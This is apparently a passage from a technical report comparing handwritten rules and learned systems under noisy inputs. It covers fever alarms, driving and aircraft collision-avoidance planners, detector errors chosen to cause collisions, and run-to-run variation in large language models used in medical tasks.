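The researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5%, 5% or 7.5% to each reading, in both training and testing. The two older methods improved only slightly under the mildest noise and failed as the noise increased. The method with negative feedback got worse gradually, but at 7.5% it too learned very little. The experiment does not show whether noise in training helped or hurt, because no agent trained on clean readings was tested on noisy ones.

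It does show why one of the older methods failed. The reward depends on a handwritten threshold for the distance between two sets of readings, and independent errors add up in a distance instead of cancelling as they do in an average. Over 64 readings, errors of 0.025 each make a typical distance of $0.025 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.2$, twice the threshold of 0.1, so an agent standing exactly at its goal would almost never be rewarded. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the share of rewarded cases falls from about 64% to 3%. An engineer who knew the noise level could raise the threshold. If only the current readings are noisy, a true distance of 0.1 appears as roughly $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2}$, or 0.22, so a threshold near that value would restore most of the rewards.

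A developer can have the agent leave out bad readings instead of making it tolerate them. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used agents with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. When the sensor readings differ greatly from the prediction, the agent searches for a subset of sensors whose readings match it better and acts on those alone. If it has only one sensor, it can ignore the reading and temporarily act on the prediction.

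The researchers tested an agent that could choose among its sensors in simulated driving and navigation tasks. They corrupted the sensors with faults that included glare, blocked views, delays and Gaussian noise. They compared this selective agent with an ordinary agent, an agent trained with Gaussian noise, and an agent trained with randomly hidden sensors but no means of choosing among them. In the navigation tasks, the selective agent was the most robust across the simulated faults. In the driving tasks, it performed about as well as the noise-trained agent, even under Gaussian noise.

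The method still requires some corrupted training, because the selective agent also needed practice with hidden sensors. Every test left at least one sensor intact, so there was always a good subset to find, but a common cause such as heavy snow might impair all the sensors at once. The method also assumes that surprising readings are probably wrong. A child running into the road is surprising too, and if only one camera sees the child, discarding that camera's view would be dangerous. Conversely, a sensor frozen at a plausible value may cause no surprise, so the method could miss the fault. Before using such a method in a vehicle, a developer would need tests that include both rare but real events and sensor faults.

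### Retuning a rule

A programmer can adapt a handwritten rule to noise by choosing its thresholds on noisy data. The programmer collects noisy readings with correct diagnoses, or adds realistic errors to clean ones, then counts the mistakes at each candidate threshold and keeps the threshold with the fewest. For the fever alarm, this gives 38.16 °C, the same boundary that the network learned, so the two make the same number of mistakes. The noise-trained network outperforms the original rule only because of the data used to set its boundary.

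The retuned rule has the same hidden drawback. The table describes the same ward as before, where about 228 in 10,000 patients have a fever.

| Alarm threshold | Missed fevers per 10,000 patients | False alarms per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 38.0 °C (the original rule) | 55 | 144 |
| 38.16 °C (fewest mistakes in total) | 110 | 39 |
| 37.87 °C (a missed fever counts ten times as much as a false alarm) | 23 | 327 |

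Raising the threshold to 38.16 °C reduces total mistakes but doubles the missed fevers, so the alarm misses almost half of all fevers. If a missed fever is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should move down instead. In that case, a network also needs either a lower cut-off on its output or extra weight on the fever cases in training. Noise injection with an ordinary error measure would make this alarm less safe than the rule it replaced.

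When a rule has several conditions, their thresholds have to be adjusted together, because lowering one changes how often the others decide the outcome. Counting mistakes at every combination of thresholds soon becomes impractical, but Duch's averaging over the input error allows gradient methods to adjust them all. Bishop's analysis then also applies to the smoothed rule, as long as the injected noise is small compared with the width of the curve.

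Retuning cannot fix a rule whose form is unsuitable, such as the alarm that needs all five readings to reach the threshold. A flexible network trained on the same noisy records can learn a better way to combine the readings.

Rules are easier to correct than networks when the noise changes. If the ward buys a perfect thermometer, a clinician can read 38.16 in the rule, see why it is there and change it back to 38.0. In a network with many inputs, the allowance for noise is spread over all the weights, so the ward would need to retrain the network or keep an older version trained on clean data.

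## Simulated driving and flight with imperfect perception

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong answer had no effect on the next case. In a car or an aircraft, each decision changes what the sensors measure a moment later, and a closed-loop test simulates this. An open-loop test plays back a recording, so the system receives the same inputs whatever it decides. The tester then usually compares the system's planned path with the human driver's.

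### Errors that settle and errors that build up

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, is a handwritten rule for following another vehicle. It sets the acceleration from the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\, b}}$$

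Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $s_0$ the smallest acceptable gap, $T$ the desired time gap, $a_{\max}$ the highest acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate. Suppose $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $s_0 = 1$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a_{\max} = 1$ m/s² and $b = 3$ m/s², and both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m apart.

| What the detector reports | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| The correct gap and speed | 0.16 m/s² |
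| A gap 2 m too short | 0.01 m/s² |
| A closing speed 1 m/s too high | −0.09 m/s² |
| No vehicle ahead | 0.80 m/s² |

The first two errors change the acceleration only slightly, and feedback then limits their effect. With correct readings, the car settles 17.9 m behind the other vehicle. If the detector always overestimates the gap by 2 m, the car settles at 15.9 m. If the detector misses the vehicle, nothing corrects the error, and the car closes almost half the gap within five seconds.

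In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured an error that builds up in a learned planner, a network that turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. They trained the planner further, first on local human driving and then with rewards for the quality of its whole planned path.

| Training stage | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
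| Original planner | 0.70 | 82% | 4% |
| Plus local human driving | 0.78 | 84% | 8% |
| Plus reward for the whole path | 0.81 | 78% | 12% |

The open-loop score rose at each stage while collisions became more common. The car drives only the first half-second of each path before the planner makes a new one, and the final planner made that part 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. If nothing else changed the speed, seven rounds of replanning would add almost 5 m/s. Such an error barely affects the open-loop score. Making the start of the human driver's own path 1 m/s faster changed that path's score by less than 0.001 on average.

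When the planner's own speed was allowed to feed back into its inputs during training, the offset fell to −0.07 m/s and closed-loop success rose to 95%. The test used only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed on them in the open-loop test, so the percentages do not measure performance in ordinary driving.

### Planning with rules and planning by imitation

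*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner built on IDM. The planner proposes 15 paths along the lane, combining five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three sideways positions (the centre and 1 m to either side). It simulates driving each path, assuming every other vehicle keeps its current velocity, then scores the results on collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort and staying on the road, and chooses the best. If even the best path leads to an imminent collision, the planner brakes hard instead.

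In an imitation-learned planner, a network receives the positions of nearby objects, a map and the car's own motion, and returns a path, usually without an explicit list of manoeuvres. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between this path and the human driver's.

The network may therefore rely on any input that predicts the driver's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that their planner was using the car's current acceleration to predict the driver's action. If the driver had already begun to brake, the network slowed down because of that input rather than the scene. In closed loop, no human driver begins the braking. The researchers set the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and added random noise to it in the rest. The noise made the network rely less on an input that was accurate but misleading.

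In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared rule-based and imitation-learned planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and a safe time to collision. A scenario scores zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. The table gives results for Val14, a standard set of scenarios, taken from *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025). In these tests, the other vehicles follow their recorded movements.

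| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 64 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 83 | 59 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 86 | 50 |

In the 2023 results, the planners that best matched the human path drove worst in closed loop. Newer learned planners have caught up. On the same test, Diffusion Planner, which also learns by imitation, scores 90, and CaRL, which learned by trial and error inside the simulator, scores 94. The 2023 results are evidence against training only on recorded paths, but little evidence that rules outperform networks in general.

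### Two studies with more realistic traffic

In nuPlan's standard reactive mode, the other vehicles follow IDM. They respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, so they ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane. In 2025, Hagedorn and colleagues and Peng, Yao and colleagues (in *nuPlan-R*) each replaced these vehicles with learned models of human traffic, but their results disagree. The table gives both studies' scores on the same set of hard scenarios, first with IDM traffic and then with learned traffic.

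| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM (rules) | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

The scores with IDM traffic are nearly identical, so the disagreement must come from the learned traffic. One clue is that a planner that repeats the recorded human path loses 5 points in one study and gains 17 in the other. Peng and colleagues simulate only the vehicles that interact most with the car, while the rest replay the recording. The scene therefore probably stays closer to what the human driver faced, which favours planners that imitate that driver. Hagedorn and colleagues replace all the standard reactive vehicles with learned ones, so the traffic can drift further from the recording. Neither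 group tested this explanation.

The choice of scenarios also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the hard set consists of the scenarios on which it had scored lowest. On randomly chosen scenarios with learned traffic, Peng and colleagues found that PDM-Closed still scored higher than Diffusion Planner, 91 to 88. They say learned planners generally improved, but the scores of one of the five they tested, an image-based network called RasterModel, fell on both sets.

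Hagedorn and colleagues also increased the traffic density in scenarios where the car had to change lanes. They conclude that learned planners degrade abruptly at their limits, while rule-based planners keep reasonable basic behaviour. The scores with learned traffic are less uniform than this conclusion suggests.

| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 59 | 58 | 53 |
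| PDM-Closed (rules) | 62 | 54 | 46 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 56 | 12 | 0 |
| PDM-Open (imitation) | 33 | 14 | 0 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 34 | 37 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 21 | 40 | 27 |
| CaRL (trial and error) | 69 | 49 | 29 |

The scores of PlanCNN and PDM-Open collapse, while CaRL's falls steadily, by 20 points at each step in density, and PlanTF's improves. Each density had only ten scenarios, and a collision sets a scenario's score to zero, so one scenario can move an average by up to 10 points. The rule-based planners keep their scores partly because they do not change lanes when there is no room, which is safe but keeps the car from getting where it needs to go.

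Distelzweig and colleagues show that a programmer can remove some of this limitation. PDM-Closed handled a wider set of unusual scenarios badly, scoring 42, because nobody had written the necessary manoeuvres. Raising the number of proposals from 15 to 60 gained only one point, but adding paths into neighbouring lanes raised the score to 64 and lowered the score on ordinary scenarios by less than one point.

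These tests all gave the planners the true positions of other vehicles. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that such a simulator cannot test robustness to perception errors. Failing in unusual traffic is a different problem from failing because of a wrong reading, though people call both "brittle".

### Detector errors chosen to cause a collision

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner with errors like those of real object detectors. The errors come from a network trained to reproduce a detector's typical mistakes. Independent random errors would be a poor imitation, since detectors may report one car twice or misjudge the direction of a whole row of parked cars. The network receives the true scene, a map and a list of random numbers that determine the error pattern, and returns a plausible set of wrong detections.

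A search procedure then adjusts the random numbers to bring the planned path closer to another vehicle. It makes up to 100 small adjustments per attempt and keeps each number within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean. The planner is a small network trained by imitation learning on each detector's real output, so its training data included ordinary detection errors.

| Detector | Collisions with typical errors | With errors chosen within one standard deviation | Within three |
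|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| BEVFormer | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| StreamPETR | 3.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The often-quoted increase of up to 85% is the relative change for BEVFormer, from 3.36% to 6.20% of scenes. Many of the collisions came from sudden braking or acceleration. For DETR3D, where the researchers checked, the errors that caused collisions were no larger than its usual errors. Training on ordinary errors therefore did not protect this planner from unlucky combinations of those errors.

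The search deliberately picked harmful errors, so the 6.2% does not estimate how often the planner would crash with BEVFormer. Each random number stayed in a plausible range, but a particular combination of many of them can still be very rare. The test was also open-loop. It checked a three-second path against the recorded movements of other vehicles, so neither the planner nor the traffic could react afterwards. The researchers did not test a rule-based planner such as PDM-Closed, which might have done better or worse on the same detections.

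### The same real detections for both planners

Zhu and colleagues came closest to the usual comparison of rule-based and learned planners when they fed real camera detections from a 51-minute drive on city streets to PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, and Diffusion Planner, which is learned. Each simulated event lasted 16 seconds, with a new plan every half-second. An event counted as a success if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no traffic rule and did not stall.

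The researchers used three detectors, each in its published form and in a version adapted to the test car's cameras. Detection quality in the table is mean average precision for vehicles, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector locates more vehicles correctly with fewer false detections.

| Objects given to the planner | Detection quality | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: collisions | Diffusion Planner: success | Diffusion Planner: collisions |
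|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, published | 0.029 | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D, published | 0.346 | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% | 31.0% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% | 27.3% |
| Autoware's detector, published | 0.204 | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 26.9% |
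| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 27.2% |

The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, succeeds more often than the learned Diffusion Planner in every row. When real detections replace the true objects, PDM-Closed's success rate falls by 7 to 18 percentage points, while Diffusion Planner's changes by between −9 and +4 points. PDM-Closed's collision rate also at least nearly doubles. The learned planner is more robust as measured by the change in success, but a passenger would still be safer with the rule-based one. The handwritten diagnostic system also lost more than its learned counterpart, but in that comparison the learned system started higher.

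Diffusion Planner's small losses are weak evidence of how well it tolerates bad detections. It fails in 43% of events even with true objects, so many of its failures have a cause other than detection errors. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the planner itself limits its success. Its results are slightly better with some detectors than with true objects, but this may be chance, since the table has no error margins.

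On this car, the published version of StreamPETR locates almost no vehicles correctly, yet PDM-Closed still succeeds in 71% of events when using it. Most events evidently do not require accurate detection of other vehicles. Giving PDM-Closed the true objects instead raises its success rate by only about 18 percentage points, and the best real detector raises it by 11.

The result is limited as a comparison of rules and networks. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so they cannot avoid the car. PDM-Closed scores its proposals by criteria similar to those that define success in this test. Both planners also received an accurate street map, which PDM-Closed needs for its lane-based proposals. Diffusion Planner may have lost accuracy because the streets differed from its training data. The test did not include a network trained in closed loop, such as CaRL, which would be a stronger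 competitor.

The adaptation corrected systematic errors caused by moving the detectors to another car. Different camera heights distorted the estimated distances, and a higher frame rate distorted the speeds. Sparse4D estimates an object's speed partly by dividing its change in position by the time between updates. A position error of 4 cm looks like 0.4 m/s if the updates are 0.1 seconds apart, but only 0.08 m/s if they are 0.5 seconds apart. At ten updates per second, the detector estimated a median speed of 0.41 m/s for parked vehicles. Updating its memory every half-second, as in its original training, removed this false motion. The planner did not need retraining, and the same correction would help any planner that uses speeds.

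### When a detection error changes the decision

Many detector errors have no effect on the car. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution versions of each image and passed each list of objects to a handwritten braking rule. The rule calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2 m behind each object that overlaps a 2.4 m wide corridor in front of the car. The largest value determines whether the car keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard. A penalty measures how far this command differs from what the true scene requires.

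Switching to high resolution changed the penalty on 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. On the rest, the command either stayed the same or changed to one with the same penalty. The margin again explains this, since a small error in an object's distance matters only if it moves the required deceleration across one of the rule's thresholds.

More surprisingly, between 34% and 62% of the changes that affected the penalty made it worse, across several datasets, detectors and planners. In one example, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the position estimated from the image was inside it, so the rule made the car brake hard unnecessarily. By missing the bus, the low-resolution detector had happened to avoid the effect of the position error.

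On a larger set of 850 scenes, using high resolution for every frame did not reliably reduce the total penalty. An ideal selector that knew the outcome in advance could cut the penalty by 31% while using high resolution on at most a fifth of the frames. These figures compare two imperfect detectors, so they do not measure how many decisions would change with perfect detection. They also cover only single decisions, not what happens afterward.

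The braking rule is sensitive to false objects because it acts on the largest demand. If object $o$ requires deceleration $d(o)$, the command depends only on

$$\max_o d(o)$$

so one false object is enough to make the car brake, however many correct detections surround it. The fever alarm that sounds when any one of five readings reaches 38.0 °C has the same form, with few misses and many false alarms.

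In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert hypothetical objects into a low-resolution scene to find the places where one would change the command. A high-resolution detector then examines only those places and the objects responsible for the current command. The process repeats until nothing more needs checking. On three driving datasets, the method gave the same command as full high-resolution detection on 97.5–98.7% of frames while processing 22–27% as many pixels.

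For this kind of rule, the researchers prove that the two commands always agree if a detector finds the same objects in part of an image as in the whole, and if the examined parts cover every place that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. A command that agrees with high-resolution detection can still be wrong, as in the bus example.

### Perfect predictions that did not help

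A planner also relies on predictions of where other road users will be in a few seconds, and these contain errors even when the detections are perfect. Distelzweig and colleagues replaced planners' predictions with the true future movements. In one simulated scenario, a planner called DTPP hit a pedestrian at a crossing when it had perfect predictions, but avoided the pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate ones.

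DTPP combines rule-based proposals with a learned prediction network and a learned score for each proposal. The table compares it with PDM-Closed on Val14, in simulations where the other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories.

| Predictions | PDM-Closed | DTPP |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 92.8 | 64.5 |
| Perfect | 93.8 | 53.7 |
| None | 41.1 | 51.1 |

PDM-Closed predicts that everything will keep moving at its current velocity. Replacing this crude assumption with the true future raises its score by only one point, so it tolerates prediction errors well on these mostly simple scenarios. DTPP loses 11 points when given perfect predictions, possibly because its learned score had adapted to the errors in its own predictions. The fever network trained on noisy readings similarly did worse with a perfect thermometer.

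However, the collision with the pedestrian is not typical. In the more unusual scenarios, perfect predictions reduced DTPP's collisions, although its overall score still fell. Part of DTPP's loss under "none" could come from the researchers' choice to fill in missing predictions with zeros.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, uses handwritten rules. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to obtain their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time until the closest approach. If this time falls below a threshold (between 15 and 35 seconds, depending on altitude) and the expected vertical separation is too small, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend.

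Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left. The calculation is less useful when aircraft drift together slowly. When they are half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, it gives 90 seconds, but a slight turn could cause a collision much sooner, so the designers added a minimum distance to the rule.

Some transponders round altitude to the nearest 100 feet, so the reported altitude of an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute stays the same for six seconds and then jumps by 100 feet. TCAS II smooths successive reports to estimate altitude and vertical speed, and applies its rules mainly to those estimates.

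Its successor, ACAS X, replaces much of this logic with a table. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each undesirable event, very high for a near-collision and low for an unnecessary instruction. An algorithm works backwards from the closest approach to calculate the expected penalty of each instruction in each situation. In flight, the system weights several possible states of the other aircraft by their probability given the sensor readings, averages the penalties in the table over these states, and chooses the instruction with the lowest average penalty.

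Suppose one aircraft is climbing toward another from below. It will probably level off at a safe distance, but there is a 10% chance that it will continue into the other's path. The penalties below are invented to show the calculation.

| Instruction | Cost if it levels off | Cost if it continues | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Climb | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |

A rule that considers only the most likely state would give no instruction. Averaging over the possible states favours climbing whenever the chance of a conflict is above 5.3%. A programmer could write this threshold by hand for one situation, but the algorithm calculates suitable choices for millions of combinations of altitude, speed and remaining time.

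ACAS X is hard to classify as either rule-based or learned. Its decisions come from an optimised table, but people wrote the model and the objective, and the same inputs and stored state always give the same instruction. Researchers have also compressed the table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, into neural networks. The system accounts for sensor error mainly when it averages over possible states. The table is computed as if the true state will be known from the next step on, which can make waiting for better information look safer than it is.

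As with the fever thermometer, averaging does not remove a constant bias. If a transponder always reports an altitude 300 feet too high and the tracker does not allow for it, ACAS X and TCAS II both act on the wrong altitude.

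## Measurements of precision and repeatability

A ward could use its fever alarm to test the common claim that rules give more repeatable answers than neural networks. It could feed in a stored reading again, measure the patient again, or compare the alarm with a retrained or revised version. The rule always gives the same answer to a stored reading, but many of its alarms would not sound again if a nurse took a second reading.

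### The same input, submitted twice

A small network on a single chip also repeats its answer to a stored reading. Large language models are the main exception. To choose the next token (a word or word fragment), the model calculates a score $y_i$ for every candidate $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, so at "temperature zero" the software simply picks that token. Repeated runs can still differ, because of rounding.

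Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes variation in language models' results to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. It rejects the popular explanation that a chip's many processors finish in a different order each time. When the lab repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the batch's effect. With one request in the batch, the chip splits a sum across two processors,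 as $(a+b)+(c+d)$, to keep both busy. With four requests, each processor can handle whole sums, so the chip computes $((a+b)+c)+d$ instead. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

Rounding differences from the order of addition change the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the text. When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

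Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the effect on answers by giving five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each at temperature zero. Accuracy varied between runs by up to 15%. The wording varied more than the answers. On logic puzzles with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions but used the same wording for only 37%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the questions. One of the other models became fully repeatable when the researchers ran it on their own chips without the techniques that servers use to handle many requests, which fits the batch explanation.

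### Repeated medical decisions

In medical tests, repeatability depends heavily on the model. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* tested several models on treatments for chronic kidney disease, running each case three times at temperature zero. The least consistent model gave the same answer all three times in 60% of cases, and the most consistent in 89%. On medical multiple-choice questions, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that agreement ranged from 92% to 100% over three runs.

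*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* used models to predict who would screen positive on a depression scale. Over five runs at temperature zero, a GPT model changed its prediction for 15.5% of 400 students and a Gemini model for 1.0%. Raising the temperature to 0.1 hardly affected either figure. Despite the difference in repeatability, the two models' most frequent answers were about equally accurate (F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.73).

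Random sampling need not make decisions unstable if one option is much more likely than the others. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models on clinical choices between two options, running each choice ten times per model at temperature 1.0. The typical model gave at least nine matching answers in 82% of cases. Physicians disagreed about as much as a 72–28 split on the median case. However, this compares repeated runs of one model with the views of different people, so it doesn't show how often a single physician would change a decision.

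*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) studied a regulatory task in which models had to judge whether a manufacturer's documents showed that a medical device met a requirement, and to quote the evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two services), five times a day on two days. Twelve deployments changed at least one label, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". The least stable deployment changed its label on 18 of the 70 prompts within a single day.

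The cited passages were less stable than the labels. When accessed through one service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. A Gemini model gave the same labels throughout each day but changed one or two of them overnight, which a one-day test would have missed.

These figures do not measure variation at temperature zero, because 12 of the 14 deployments rejected or ignored that setting. Suzuki isolated the effect of batching by running an open model on a private server, with eight senders submitting prompts at once. With ordinary routines, the text changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5, but neither changed with batch-invariant routines. Moving the whole system to a different type of chip changed 30 of 650 labels on identical prompts, although each type gave repeatable results. Suzuki's company built this system, and nobody outside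 the company has reproduced the results.

The batch effect also appears in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which tested models that place medical orders. At temperature zero, 4 of 12 test set-ups produced more than one text across 20 identical calls while the server was handling other requests. When the researchers sent the calls one at a time, every matching set-up produced a single text. The variation affected only the wording, not the orders.

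A repeatable answer may still be wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, nearly deterministic settings made a model's advice more consistent, but the model still underestimated the urgency of serious symptoms.

### A rule that runs on a model's answers

In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) apply a fixed rule to a language model's answers. Telephone nurses use written guidelines whose questions run from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines whether the caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or only care at home. The model picks a guideline and answers its questions from the nurse's notes, and the rule finds the first "yes". The researchers ran this system and three alternatives ten times on 50 written cases.

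| Method | Cases in which the result changed over ten runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers the guideline's questions, rule decides | 6% | 97% |
| Model reads the guideline and decides | 12% | 92% |
| Model decides alone | 20% | 66% |
| Model searches the web and decides | 26% | 71% |

The rule never varies, so the remaining 6% comes from the model's choice of guideline and its answers. Much of the improvement comes from giving the model the right guideline, which by itself cuts the changes from 20% to 12%. On its own, the model was wrong in all ten runs on 12 of the 50 cases, so many of its errors were systematic.

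The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases to test particular questions in those guidelines, which favours the first two methods. On two sets of cases from other sources, the rule-based combination was 41% and 58% accurate. Clinical experts judged that those cases contained too little detail. The system treats any finding the notes don't mention as absent, so missing information can lead it to the same wrong answer each time.

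### What identical outputs cost

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they cannot adapt the calculation to the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Suzuki's run took only 18% longer. For a much larger model, Zhao and colleagues found that generating one token for each of 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4.

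They reduced this to 32.6 milliseconds by keeping the fast routines and controlling the batch instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests so that the order of addition stays the same. Using the slower routines can be especially wasteful when only some requests need repeatable output. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request slowed a batch of 11 by 56% because the server had to use the slower routines for the whole batch.

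Deterministic settings do not always produce identical calculations. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores from two widely used servers bit by bit. Most of the deterministic configurations produced identical scores in every test with one of the two models, but all of them produced mismatches in some tests with the other, for example when the server split a long prompt differently. The text may stay the same despite such mismatches, but a developer can't assume it will. Suzuki also found that splitting prompts into smaller pieces changed some outputs when several requests ran together, even with batch-invariant routines.

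### A second measurement of the same patient

None of these techniques affects the thermometer. For a patient at a true 38.1 °C, a reading falls below the alarm's threshold 31% of the time. If $e$ is this chance of a wrong decision, two independent readings lead to opposite decisions with probability

$$2e(1 - e)$$

which is 43% here. At 38.4 °C it is 4.5%, and at exactly 38.0 °C it is 50%.

Most patients in the ward are far from the threshold, so two readings would give opposite decisions for only about 290 in 10,000 patients. But the alarm sounds for only 317 in 10,000 on the first reading, and 145 of those alarms would not sound on the second. Almost half of the alarms would therefore fail to repeat, even though the rule is exact. A network with its boundary at 38.0 °C would give the same results.

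Averaging makes the decision more repeatable. If the alarm uses the average of five readings, two separate sets of readings lead to different decisions 23% of the time for a patient whose true temperature is 38.1 °C. With sixteen readings in each set, this falls to 4.5%. Averaging does not help when the true temperature is exactly at the 38.0 °C threshold, because the average is equally likely to fall above or below it.

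Averaging more readings delays the alarm. Suppose the thermometer takes one reading a minute, the alarm averages the most recent ones, and the patient's temperature jumps from 37.0 to 38.4 °C. An alarm based on single readings almost always sounds at the first reading after the jump. The five-reading average usually crosses the threshold at the fourth, and the sixteen-reading average at around the twelfth.

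Another remedy is hysteresis, which gives the alarm one threshold for switching on and a lower one for switching off. For example, it might switch on at 38.0 °C and off only below 37.7 °C. At a true temperature of 38.1 °C, with one reading a minute, the single-threshold alarm would switch on or off about 26 times an hour. With hysteresis, it would switch about three times an hour, because only 2.3% of readings fall below 37.7 °C.

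This alarm still switches on without averaging, but it may switch off late. If the patient's temperature falls to 37.8 °C, each reading has a 31% chance of switching the alarm off, so the alarm takes just over three readings on average to switch off. Later readings can switch it on again, and in the long run it would be on 34% of the time at that temperature, compared with 16% for the single threshold. A designer has to decide whether fewer interruptions justify more false alarms of this kind.

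Hysteresis also makes the alarm's decision depend on its previous state. A reading of 37.8 °C leaves the alarm unchanged, so a technician needs to know the previous state as well as the reading to reproduce a decision. Hysteresis doesn't help when two nurses each check the patient with a freshly started monitor, because both alarms are initially off. If the patient's temperature is 38.1 °C, their first readings would still lead to opposite decisions 43% of the time.

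### Retrained networks, refitted trees and revised rules

Prediction churn is the share of cases for which an old and a new version of a system give different decisions. It cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. If two versions of an alarm are each wrong for 2% of patients, churn can range from 0%, if they are wrong about the same patients, to 4%, if they are wrong about entirely different ones.

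The difference in accuracy between two versions of a model sets a minimum for churn. In one experiment with letters and speech sounds, Shavlik and colleagues corrupted 10% of the data and trained a network three times, changing only the random starting weights. Its accuracy ranged from 27% to 44%, so the best and worst versions must have disagreed on at least 17% of the test cases. With 25% of the data corrupted, accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 19%.

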